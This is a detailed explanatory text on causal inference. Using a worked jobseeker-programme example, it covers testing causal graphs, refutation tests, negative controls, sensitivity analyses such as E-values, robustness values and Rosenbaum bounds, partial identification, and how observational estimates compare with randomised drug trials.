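This test relies on the new assumption about caseload. Suppose the programme does reduce search effort, but caseworkers in quiet offices also have time to encourage people to search. If their encouragement raises the share of intensive searchers by about 16 points among both participants and non-participants, it exactly offsets the effect of the higher enrolment. The agency would then see the left half of the table and conclude that the programme raises employment by 10 points, when it actually lowers it by about 6.5. (The figure is no longer −5 because caseload is now also a confounder.) This exact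 cancellation would be a coincidence. More often, both independences would fail and the agency would learn that neither graph was right.

The comparison also can't rule out the third graph for these records, in which the recorded variable is a questionnaire score that reflects trust and health. In that graph, too, caseload and the score are independent overall and related among participants. But if search effort is a confounder, 69% of participants from quiet offices should find work, against 64% from busy ones, because more participants from quiet offices search intensively. If the variable is only a score, the two rates should be equal. In 800 records, a gap of 5 points could easily be chance, and the agency would need about 3,000 records for an 80% chance of detecting it.

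### Why counting violations misleads

Testing every implied independence and rejecting graphs with many violations can rule out correct graphs, because a test with the usual 5% threshold raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where the independence holds. The typical published graph has 37 missing arrows, so if the analyst runs one test for each, about two will fail on average even when the graph is right.

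That calculation assumes the tests keep to their 5% false alarm rate, which nobody can guarantee. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if a test of independence given a continuous variable, such as income, keeps to its false alarm rate for every possible distribution, it detects a real dependence no more often than it raises a false alarm. Hardly any two people have exactly the same income, so the analyst has to compare people with similar incomes and must assume something about how the other variables change with income.

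Shah and Peters therefore conclude that choosing a suitable test requires knowledge of the subject. Their own test predicts each of the two variables from the one held fixed and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, which works if the predictions are good enough. Their theoretical result does not affect the caseload example, because programme status has only two values, so the analyst can test for independence separately in each group.

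False alarms can be common. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) simulated data from known graphs in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*. In some settings, tests rejected up to 20% of the independences implied by the correct graph, even after standard corrections for running many tests. Small samples cause the opposite error, in which tests miss real dependences and a wrong graph passes.

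Some analysts use violations to repair the graph. *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023) starts with a graph of software development built from the literature. The researchers found an unexpected dependence between a project's age and its communication, so they added an arrow from age to communication. The arrow is plausible, but an unrecorded common cause could explain the same dependence. The repaired graph also needs to be tested on new data, because the researchers changed it to fit the old data.

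### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies of itself

Eulig and colleagues test whether the experts' graph has fewer violations than a random graph of the same shape. The test has four steps.

1. List the independences that follow from the causal Markov condition, test each one on the data and count the violations.
2. Shuffle the names of the variables at random and leave the arrows where they are. The shuffled graph implies equally many independences, with equally many variables held fixed, so false alarms should be about as common.
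3. Count the violations of the shuffled graph on the same data.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and calculate the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the experts' graph.

This share is the first p-value. A small value is good news for the graph, because few random graphs fit as well. The second p-value is the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. If it is large, many random graphs imply exactly the same independences, and the test has little to work with. With a threshold of 5%, there are three possible verdicts:

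- If the second p-value is above 5%, the test cannot falsify the graph.
- If the second is at most 5% but the first is above it, the graph is falsified.
- If both are at most 5%, the graph is "corroborated (but not verified)".

The jobseeker graphs with caseload have four variables, whose names can be arranged in 24 ways, counting the original. For the confounder graph, only the original arrangement gives the same independences, so the second p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%, and the test can falsify the graph. If the graph is right and the independence tests make no errors, the first p-value is also 1/24, which corroborates the graph. If the mediator graph is right instead, one of the confounder graph's two implied independences fails. Eight of the 24 arrangements then do at least as well as the original, so the first p-value is 33% and the confounder graph is falsified.

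For the mediator graph, two of the 24 arrangements give the same independences, so the second p-value is 8.3%. The permutation test therefore cannot falsify this graph, although comparing quiet and busy offices could contradict it. The permutation test is better suited to larger graphs.

Eulig and colleagues tried it on three real datasets, using graphs that specialists broadly accept or that follow from how the system was built.

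| Data | Variables | Observations | Implied independences violated | First p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 853 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 398 | 50% | about 0% |
| Delays in a cloud computing application | 39 | 432 | 22% | about 0% |

An analyst who expected 5% violations would have rejected all three graphs, but the permutation test accepted them. The raw count may be too strict, or a graph with half of its implied independences violated may be wrong in important ways and still be much better than a random one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows for certain whether the accepted graphs are true.

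The researchers also simulated experts who knew all the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. The test falsified these experts' graphs when they knew 80% of the variables or fewer on the real datasets, and 60% or fewer on simulated data. Real experts rarely guess at random, though. They are more likely to leave out a confounder that nobody in their field has thought of, or to reverse one plausible arrow, and a graph with one such mistake could easily fit the data better than its shuffled copies.

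### Testing a graph on a single unusual event

A more recent method tests whether the graph is true, a stricter standard than being better than random. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) starts from the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose one part of a cloud service is running slower than it does 90% of the time, and a second part is running slower than it does 99.99% of the time. In the graph, the first part is the only cause of delays in the second. If the graph is right and the second part is working normally, a one-in-10 event has produced a one-in-10,000 event, which should typically happen at most once in 1,000 such cases.

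One event can be enough to reject a graph. Suppose a fault begins at one variable, and the largest jump among the other 19 is so large that each had only a 0.1% chance of a jump at least that large if the graph is correct. The p-value is then 1 − 0.999¹⁹, or about 2%. For this test, the analyst must know where the fault began, or at least the maximum number of places where faults began.

Orchard and colleagues applied both methods to a cloud application. Researchers often get a causal graph of delays by reversing the arrows in engineers' map of which services call which others, since a slow service holds up whatever called it. In the permutation test, this graph did better than random in every setting. The outlier tests rejected it for almost all the faults under heavy traffic. Orchard and colleagues suggest that the graph may be better than random without being the true one.

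That reading is plausible but not certain. The version of the test used on these data assumes that at most one path connects any two variables in the true graph, and a rejection could mean this assumption failed. The method can also miss errors in parts of the graph that the unusual event did not reach.

### DoWhy's refutation tests

The software library DoWhy implements the permutation test and a set of refutation tests that check the estimated effect. In most of the refutation tests, the analyst changes the data in a way with a known consequence and reruns the analysis. Sharma and colleagues describe the following four, among others.

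| Test | Change to the data | Expected result | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo treatment | Replace the treatment with random values | The effect falls to zero | Programming mistakes; a method that finds effects in noise | Confounding; wrong arrows |
| Dummy outcome | Replace the outcome with random values | The effect falls to zero | The same | The same |
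| Random common cause | Add a random variable to the adjustment set | The effect stays the same | A method that reacts to irrelevant variables | Real confounders that nobody recorded |
| Data subsets | Use a random part of the records | The effect stays about the same | Results that depend on a few records | Any bias present in all the records |

Sharma and colleagues present the first two as tests of the whole analysis, including its causal assumptions, but it is hard to see how they could reveal a wrong arrow. Random values are unrelated to any confounder, so replacing the treatment with them removes the confounding along with the effect.

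In their own simulation, adjusting for a mediator gave a precise but wrong estimate of zero. (They give the true effect as 10, but it is 9, because the mediator adds 10 to the outcome and is present in 95% of treated cases and 5% of the others, and 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 9.) The wrong estimate should pass all four tests, because a random treatment or a random outcome would also give zero, and adding a random variable or dropping some of the records would change nothing.

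Shuffling programme status among the 800 jobseekers likewise gives an effect near zero whether or not the agency adjusts for search effort, so the estimates of +10 and −5 both pass the test.

Some users expect too much of these tests. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) presents the random common cause test as a way to assess sensitivity to unobserved confounding. The test cannot do this, because the variable it adds is unrelated to both treatment and outcome. To assess that sensitivity, analysts can use another DoWhy test, which adds a simulated confounder correlated with both. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) describes the refutation tests more accurately, as checks on the estimate that do not prove the graph correct.

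### Checking a model against effects that people already know

Grünbaum, Stern and Lang suspect that such generic tests are too weak to separate the correct model from plausible but incorrect ones. In *Quantitative probing* (2023), they propose that before the analysis, experts name several other effects whose size they know at least roughly. The analyst then builds one model that estimates both these effects and the effect of interest. If the model gets the known effects wrong, the analysis has a fault that may also have distorted the effect of interest.

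The employment agency might know from an earlier trial that paying travel costs raises interview attendance by about 5 percentage points. If its model puts the effect at 20 points, the agency would need to explain the difference before relying on the model's estimate for the programme. A model that matches the trial has passed a relevant test, but it could still have the arrow between search effort and the programme the wrong way round. Known effects are most useful as tests when they depend on the same doubtful arrows as the effect being estimated.

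### Negative controls

The most useful known effect for checking an analysis is often an effect of zero. A negative control outcome is one that the action cannot affect but that shares the suspected confounders with the outcome of interest. If the action appears to affect it, the analysis has probably failed to remove the confounding. Similarly, a negative control exposure cannot affect the outcome of interest, so an association between them also suggests confounding.

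*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) gives an example from research on influenza vaccination in older people. After adjustment for known confounders, vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of hospital admission for influenza after the influenza season. They also had a 17% lower risk of admission for injuries, which the vaccine cannot prevent. The likely explanation is that vaccinated people also look after their health in other ways that the adjustment had not accounted for.

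The time before an action can also serve as a control, because an action cannot affect what happened before it. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people among about 140,000 older residents of Manitoba, Canada, over six winters. The vaccine appeared more effective before the influenza season than during it. Adjusting for age, income, illnesses and medical visits did not help, and consistently raised the apparent effectiveness.

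Researchers have disputed whether the months outside influenza season are a valid control. According to *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates in those months, so the vaccine could have a real effect then. Wong and colleagues reanalysed one of the databases using a source of near-random variation in vaccination, and the effect outside the season disappeared, which supports the view that the effect was due to bias. Using admissions for injury as the control avoids this dispute, because the vaccine would not prevent falls even if influenza were circulating.

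Shi and colleagues list two conditions for a negative control that only knowledge of the subject can establish. The supposed zero effect must really be zero, and the control must share the confounders that worry the analyst. The control must also be common enough for a bias to show up. Checking these conditions is easier than checking that no confounder is missing, because the reviewer has to judge only specific claims about one control.

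*Negative controls* points out that measurement error or selection into the data can produce a false association with a negative control even when there is no confounding. Two opposite biases can also cancel out, so that the control shows no association although a confounder is missing.

For the employment agency, an obvious control is whether people had a job in the year before the programme. Suppose that among intensive searchers, 50% of later participants had worked that year, compared with 62% of the others. The programme cannot have caused this gap, so the two groups differed in some way that search effort does not capture. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reports that a test of this kind on non-experimental job-training records found many large negative "effects" on earnings before the training began. The article recommends using data from several earlier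 periods where available, because they make the test more sensitive and credible.

An agency with many offices can also look for hidden confounders by comparing its offices. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) proposes comparing how people are selected for treatment with how outcomes arise, across several environments. If the two actually vary independently from office to office but appear linked in the analysis, a missing confounder could explain the link. This independence is an assumption that someone who knows the offices would have to defend. It would fail, for instance, if managers in areas with few vacancies deliberately chose different participants.

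Analysts should decide before running a control what they will do if it fails. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises defining the source and expected direction of the bias in advance. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) shows why this matters. The analysis tested for an association between blood glucose and smoking, which should have been absent if the graph was right, and found one. The researchers attributed it to shared causes missing from the graph, such as habits that go together, reported the failed check as a limitation and kept their main estimate. The estimate may still be sound, but habits that affect both smoking and blood glucose could also affect blood pressure and heart disease, which would make them confounders of the effect being estimated.

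## How wrong can an assumption be before the decision changes?

The tests against data can catch some missing confounders, but they can't show that none is left, so a critic of the employment agency's estimate can always say that there may be a hidden one. An analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Caseworkers and labour economists can then argue about whether a confounder that strong exists, using what they know about how the agency assigned places.

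The calculations below treat search effort as a confounder, so the agency adjusts for it and estimates that the programme raises employment by 10 points.

### A hidden confounder that fits the records

Suppose caseworkers favoured people who seemed motivated in conversation, and nobody recorded this. Half the jobseekers are motivated, whether or not they search intensively. The 800 people could then break down as follows.

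| | On the programme | Not on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated, searched intensively | 90 of 100 found work (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Motivated, did not | 135 of 200 (67.5%) | Nobody |
| Not motivated, searched intensively | Nobody | 145 of 200 (72.5%) |
| Not motivated, did not | 45 of 100 (45%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

If the agency ignores motivation and adds up the rows, it gets its original table. But in the two groups that contain both participants and non-participants, the programme lowers employment by 5 points. The agency measured a 10-point increase because its participants were more motivated than the non-participants.

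In a linear model, the error is the product of what Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call the confounder's impact and its imbalance. The imbalance here is 67 percentage points, which is how much more likely participants are to be motivated than non-participants with the same search effort. The impact is 22.5 points, the amount by which motivation raises the chance of finding work. The error is therefore 0.67 × 22.5 = 15 points, the gap between +10 and −5.

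A product of 10 would cancel the estimated benefit, for example an imbalance of 40 points and an impact of 25. Caseworkers may have an opinion on whether they were that selective.

Cinelli and Hazlett apply the same reasoning to a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan. People who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. A sceptic might suggest that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be hurt and also had different attitudes. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to have lived in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.40 to explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest that someone could find this hard to believe of small, fairly uniform villages, and a sceptic who still disagrees has to defend an effect of that size.

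### The E-value

Impact and imbalance are easy to discuss when the suspected confounder has a name and two possible values. For confounders that nobody has named, analysts often summarise the required strength in a single figure. VanderWeele and Ding introduced the most widely known one, the E-value, in 2017. It is the minimum strength of association, expressed as a risk ratio, that a hidden confounder would need with both the action and the outcome to explain away the estimate. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula:

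E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio after adjustment for the recorded confounders. If it is below 1, the analyst first inverts it. In the jobseeker example, 75% would find work with the programme and 65% without it, so

- RR = 0.75 / 0.65 ≈ 1.154
- E = 1.154 + √(1.154 × 0.154) ≈ 1.575

To account for the whole benefit, a hidden trait would therefore have to be at least 1.575 times as common among participants as among non-participants with the same search effort, and make people at least 1.575 times as likely to find work. If one ratio is higher, the other can be lower. For example, a trait three times as common among participants could be enough if it made people 1.25 times as likely to find work.

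Sampling error makes the result more fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.05 to 1.27, and the E-value for the lower end is only about 1.26. A confounder of that strength could make the estimate statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value measures strength as a share of variation. It applies to linear regression, in which the analyst fits employment as a sum of contributions from the programme, search effort and chance. The calculation needs two numbers that regression software reports anyway. The first is t, the estimate divided by its standard error, here 10 / 3.59 ≈ 2.79. The second is the degrees of freedom, the number of people minus the number of coefficients, here 800 − 3 = 797. Then

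- f = t / √df = 2.79 / 28.2 ≈ 0.099
- RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) ≈ 0.094

The robustness value is 9.4%. A hidden confounder could bring the estimate to zero if it explained 9.4% of the variation in enrolment that search effort leaves unexplained, and 9.4% of the variation in employment that search effort and the programme leave unexplained. A confounder that explained less than 9.4% of each could not bring the estimate to zero. If one share is above 9.4% and the other is below, the analyst has to calculate the bias directly.

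Many decisions have a threshold other than zero. Suppose the programme is worth its cost only if it raises employment by at least 5 points. *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's guide to software for these calculations, explains how to find the robustness value for any reduction in the estimate. For a reduction of one half, one multiplies f by one half before using the formula, which gives 4.8%. A confounder about half as strong as one that would reduce the estimate to zero is therefore enough to make the programme a bad investment.

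Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which hidden confounders explain *all* the remaining variation in the outcome. In that case, the confounders would need to explain only about 1% of the remaining variation in enrolment to cancel the estimate. The assumption is usually too pessimistic, because luck and vacancies have a lot to do with who finds work.

More records of the same kind would not raise the robustness value, because it depends on how much of the variation in employment the programme explains, not on the sample size. With 80,000 jobseekers and the same percentages, t would rise to about 28 and most readers would consider the result beyond doubt, but the robustness value would still be 9.4%.

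The E-value is designed for risk ratios and is only approximate for differences such as the agency's 10 points, while the robustness value is exact for a coefficient from a linear regression. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2022) extends the robustness value approach to causal estimates from machine learning.

### Is 9.4% a lot?

Nobody can answer this question from the number alone. Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold, and argue that even 15% might not be reassuring in a poorly controlled study where nobody knows what influenced the choice of participants. They suggest comparing the hidden confounder with a recorded one whose importance people understand.

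The agency can use search effort, which explains 25% of the variation in enrolment and about 8% of the variation in employment that remains once programme status is known. A hidden confounder with those two shares could shift the estimate by up to

3.59 × √797 × √(0.08 × 0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 17 points

This is more than the estimated benefit. The agency can't be confident that the programme helps at all unless someone can explain why no factor as important as search effort is missing from the model.

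The shortcut of plugging in the shares of a recorded variable can mislead. Cinelli and Hazlett simulate a case where a treatment has no effect and two equally strong confounders influence both treatment and outcome. Leaving one confounder out gives an estimated effect of 0.5. The shortcut implies that adjusting for a hidden confounder like the recorded one would reduce the estimate only to 0.31, but adjusting for the omitted confounder reduces it to zero. This is partly because the treatment is a collider of the two confounders, so holding it fixed distorts the apparent strength of the recorded one.

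In the jobseeker example, the shortcut can overestimate or underestimate the bias. Motivation is as strong as search effort on both measures, but the bias is 15 points, slightly less than the 17 the shortcut gives. If caseworkers had enrolled mostly *unmotivated* people, an equally strong confounder could have made the programme look up to 30 points worse than it was. Cinelli and Hazlett's formal bound is 30 points because it covers the worst case in either direction.

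For Darfur, Cinelli and Hazlett used gender as the comparison. The attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers, but they singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. A hidden confounder as strong as gender would leave most of the estimate intact, but one three times as strong would leave about a third of it, and the result might no longer be statistically significant. This test depends heavily on the historical argument for choosing gender. Someone who chose a trivial variable could make almost any result look robust, so Cinelli and Hazlett warn readers and reviewers to demand a justification for the choice.

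Even a well-chosen comparison depends on judgement. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that there is no inherent reason to assume that bias from recorded variables indicates the amount of bias from unrecorded ones. There are also many ways to define whether one variable is as important as another, and each leads to a different robustness check (*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, 2025). The analyst should therefore choose a definition before seeing which one gives the most favourable result.

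Language models are a doubtful source of effect sizes. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to estimate the effect sizes in a causal graph. The three larger models gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

### Rosenbaum bounds

Analysts who compare matched pairs often use a method that Paul Rosenbaum developed. It makes an assumption only about who receives the treatment. Two people who match on everything recorded may still differ in their odds of treatment, but by a factor of at most Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, the two people in each pair are equally likely to be the one treated.

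Suppose the agency forms 200 pairs of people with equal search effort, 100 of them pairs of intensive searchers. In each pair, one person took the course and the other did not. Based on the percentages in the original table, only one person would find work in about 76 pairs, and that person would be the participant in about 48 of them. If Γ is 1 and the course has no effect, a lead at least this large arises by chance about 1.5% of the time. If Γ is 1.2, the participant's chance of being the one who found work can be as high as 1.2 / 2.2, or 55%, even if the course has no effect. A lead this large could then arise up to 8% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence of an effect by the usual 5% standard.

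An unrecorded difference that multiplies the odds of enrolment by 1.2 is small. Not searching intensively multiplies them by nine, since three in four people who did not search intensively enrolled, compared with one in four of those who did. But the method assumes the worst about how strongly the hidden trait affects employment, so it may overstate how much that trait could distort the result. Unlike the robustness value, the critical Γ also depends on the number of pairs, because it concerns statistical significance.

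### Giving a range instead of an estimate

Another approach, called partial identification, is to drop the doubtful assumption and report every effect that remains possible. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1990 paper by the economist Charles Manski for the idea.

The agency knows that 270 of the 400 participants found work. It doesn't know how many of the other 400 people would have found work on the programme, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. If everybody had taken the programme, between 270 and 670 of the 800 would therefore have found work, or 33.75% to 83.75%. By the same reasoning, if nobody had taken it, between 290 and 690 would have found work, or 36.25% to 86.25%. The programme's effect on the employment rate is somewhere between −52.5 and +47.5 percentage points.

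This range requires almost no assumptions, but it is too wide to be of much use. For an outcome with two values, it is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. Adding assumptions narrows it.

| Assumption about how the agency chose participants | Effect on employment, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −52.5 to +47.5 |
| Participants' prospects were on average no better than other people's, with or without the programme | −5 to +47.5 |
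| Among people with equal search effort, the choice was unrelated to their prospects | +10 |

The second assumption is plausible if caseworkers gave places to people who needed help. It implies that non-participants would have done at least as well on the programme as participants did (67.5%), and participants would have done no better without the programme than non-participants did (72.5%). The effect is therefore no worse than 67.5 − 72.5 = −5 points.

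Each row of the table is more precise but less credible than the row above it. A manager who sees only the last row may think that the answer of 10 points came from the records, when most of it came from an assumption about caseworkers. If the experts won't accept any assumption below the second row, the manager should hear that the programme might do slight harm or a great deal of good.

Some assumptions narrow the range by settling part of the question in advance. If the agency assumed that the programme never keeps anyone from getting a job, the range would be 0 to +47.5. But that assumption rules out the possibility that a full-day course leaves people too little time to apply for jobs.

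### Changing the graph

All these methods depend on the assumption that search effort is a confounder. If it is a mediator, the correct estimate is −5, and a robustness value of 9.4% for the wrong estimate is not reassuring. Analysts therefore also need to compare estimates under different causal graphs.

*DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (2020) provides a way to list the alternatives. A graph with one action, one outcome and one recorded confounder has five rivals. For the jobseekers, they are:

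- someone knows of another confounder, such as motivation, that the graph omits;
- there is another confounder that nobody has thought of;
- finding work causes enrolment;
- search effort is a mediator;
- search effort is a collider.

The analyst must justify treating each rival as negligible or impossible. The agency can check the first by talking to caseworkers and the fourth by asking when search effort changed. It can dismiss the third because people enrol before they find work. It can never rule out the second, so it needs measures such as the E-value.

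When only a few graphs remain in dispute, the analyst can report the answer from each, as Feeney and colleagues advise. Averaging the agency's +10 and −5 would be a mistake. If the only dispute is whether search effort is a confounder or a mediator, neither graph implies an effect of 2.5 points.

The number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of disputes. Each disputed pair of variables allows an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow, so ten disputed pairs allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, minus those that contain loops. Padh and colleagues developed a method for such cases in which experts sort the possible arrows into certain, forbidden and undecided. A computer then searches for the graphs with the smallest and largest effects, without calculating the effect for every graph.

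To speed up the search, the method gives each undecided arrow a value that it can adjust gradually. It changes these values in the direction that lowers (or raises) the estimated effect, and penalises graphs with loops. At each step it finds a valid adjustment set for the current graph and uses it to estimate the effect.

In simulations with randomly chosen undecided arrows, the resulting range contained the true effect in at least 97% of cases. The method gives up precision for speed, and its ranges were on average more than twice as wide as they needed to be. Padh and colleagues also tried it on data from a trial of home visits for babies with low birth weight, with simulated outcomes so that the true effect was known. They used no expert knowledge, only the arrows that a discovery program consistently included or left out. The range was 2.4 to 7.2, and the true effect was 4.7. Each end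 of the range had a standard deviation of about 2, so the lower end was not clearly above zero.

The method assumes that the records include every confounder, though Padh and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden confounding is almost always present in practice. Their range covers disputes about arrows between recorded variables, and would not include the effect of −5 in the motivation example if everyone agreed that search effort was a confounder. An analyst can address both hidden confounding and disputed arrows by calculating a robustness value for each graph that remains in dispute.

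Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, concedes that nobody can confirm in practice that a graph is exactly correct, but argues for using graphs anyway because decisions made without one rest on unstated assumptions. This argument supports drawing a graph, but it gives little reason to rely on only one.

### Are E-values just a ritual?

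The E-value is easy to calculate, and critics say that researchers often report it without thinking about confounders. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined 87 articles that used E-values. According to *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020), only 34 (39%) named specific possible confounders that the analysis had not accounted for. In 33 articles, the researchers gave the E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. Of the articles whose researchers judged confounding unlikely to affect the results, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence interval, which means that the interval included no effect even before allowing for hidden confounders.

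VanderWeele and Mathur accept that people misuse the E-value, but they point to papers that don't report it. Blum and colleagues also looked at 69 comparable articles without E-values from the same journals, and 52 of them apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Formal sensitivity analysis was also rare in political science. Cinelli and Hazlett report that in 2017, three leading journals published 64 quantitative papers with a clear strategy for identifying a causal effect without a randomised experiment, and only four of those papers included a formal sensitivity analysis.

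The defenders therefore ask researchers to report the E-value for the confidence interval as well, discuss which confounders might be missing, and compare the E-value with the strength of known associations. They also want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis, since researchers may otherwise report E-values only when they are large. If three or four important confounders are known to be missing, they think the data probably can't provide a reasonable estimate.

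The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so every study with a risk ratio of 1.154 has an E-value of 1.575, whether its researchers recorded fifty confounders or none. Reported by itself, the E-value only restates the estimate on a different scale, but readers can easily mistake it for a discussion of confounding. Its defenders are right that a bad discussion of confounding is no worse than none, provided that readers don't make that mistake.

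Two recent health studies judge their E-values in different ways. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia in advanced maternal age pregnant women* reports an E-value of 1.73 and calls the result "moderately robust", on the grounds that such confounding would be relatively strong for clinical research in general. *Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers* compares its E-values with the strength of the confounders it measured, as VanderWeele and Mathur advise. The second approach gives a specialist much more to dispute, because they can name a confounder stronger than the measured ones.

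### Which violations change the action?

An assumption can be badly wrong without changing the decision. Suppose again that the agency will continue the programme only if it raises employment by at least 5 points, and that the employment register misses one job in ten, equally among participants and others. The corrected employment rates would be 83.3% and 72.2%, and the effect would be 11.1 points instead of 10. Both estimates are above 5 points, so the agency would continue the programme either way.

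A hidden confounder is more serious. One that explains 4.8% of the remaining variation in both enrolment and employment could push the effect below 5 points, and search effort explains more than 4.8% of each. Reversing the arrow between search effort and the programme would change the effect to −5 points. Both violations are plausible, and either would end the programme. Reviewers should therefore ask caseworkers how they chose participants and find out when search effort changed before checking the register.

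The same estimate could need much less review at another agency. If that agency's course cost so little that a gain of 1 point would justify it, and its staff had chosen participants by a written rule based entirely on recorded facts, it would be hard to imagine a confounder strong enough to change the decision. Review matters most where a violation that experts consider plausible would change the action, not just the estimate. An agency can apply this principle only if it decides before the analysis how large an effect it needs.

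## How often do such estimates agree with experiments?

With a sensitivity analysis, the employment agency can work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, but experts may still disagree about whether one that strong exists. A randomised experiment provides an outside check, because hidden traits cannot influence a lottery. Researchers test how far to trust observational estimates in general by estimating effects from ordinary records and comparing the results with experiments that measured the same effects.

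### Thirty-two drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration funded RCT-DUPLICATE, a programme that compared such estimates with the results of randomized trials of medicines. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the programme's results for 32 trials, two of which were still running when the team made its estimates.

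The team used each real trial as a target trial and looked for the closest equivalents of its patients, treatments and outcomes in three US insurance claims databases. It then matched each person who started the study drug with someone who started the comparison drug but had been about as likely to receive the study drug, based on more than 100 recorded characteristics. It registered every protocol publicly before comparing outcomes between the drugs.

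| | All 32 trials | 16 trials the team could copy closely | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between database and trial results (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

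Adjustment often removed a large error. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning patients on the drug had heart attacks and similar events at 87% of the rate in the placebo group. The comparison in the databases gave 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after.

Three other diabetes trials show how a missing confounder can distort an estimate. Insurance claims contain no placebo, so the team compared each new drug with an older one that should not affect the heart. In these three comparisons, the older drug was much cheaper, and the team expected wealth to confound the results because claims data record it badly. The trials found no clear effect on the heart, but the estimates from claims data showed risk reductions of 10%, 11% and 19%. Two of the three estimates still count as agreeing with their trials on every measure in the table, so a high agreement rate can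 include estimates that would mislead a doctor.

Other disagreements arose because the two studies measured different effects. IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, gave a hazard ratio of 0.85, while the databases gave 1.13, and both results were statistically significant. Trial participants had to stop their usual medicines when the trial began, which can temporarily make patients worse. Doctors don't normally do this, so the claims data could not reproduce it. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard and colleagues' reanalysis of 29 of the pairs, attributes much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: stopping earlier medicines, starting treatment in hospital, where claims data don't record drugs, and effects that take a long time to appear.

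The 0.93 correlation for closely copied trials calls for some caution, because the team defined "close" after seeing the results. The overall correlation also depends on a few trials. Removing one or two possible outliers changes it to anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

A trial can also be less reliable than the database estimate it is compared with. Two trials with nearly identical designs tested the same blood thinner, one in patients with clots in the lungs and one in patients with clots in the veins. The hazard ratio was 1.12 in the lung trial, compared with a database estimate of 0.67, and 0.68 in the vein trial, compared with an estimate of 0.75. Both trial results had wide margins of error. The lung comparison counts as a disagreement, but chance may have pushed the trial's result too high.

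The programme also tests control outcomes, which are checks on effects that people already know. Of 35 such checks, 29 (83%) gave the expected result. In five of the six cases where the check failed, the main estimate still agreed well with the trial. Four of the five estimates that differed most from their trials passed their checks, partly because a control outcome cannot show that a trial was designed to answer a different question. Passing a check is therefore weak evidence that an estimate would match a trial.

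### Comparisons from 2026

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of observational and trial estimates from 49 studies, including 29 from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58, or 0.83 for the 62 pairs where researchers had copied the trial closely. On average the observational estimates were neither too high nor too low, but in 41% of the pairs the observational estimate differed from the trial's by 20% or more. An earlier analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, also found small average differences but large individual ones. Someone acting on a single estimate therefore can't assume that it is close to what a trial would find.

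These figures may also be too favourable. Researchers almost always knew the trial's result before they tried to reproduce it, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. A team whose result disagrees with the trial may adjust its method or decide not to publish. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite work by Hemkens and colleagues, which found that observational studies published before the corresponding trials tended to exaggerate the benefits of treatment considerably. Many of those earlier studies may also have been less carefully designed, however.

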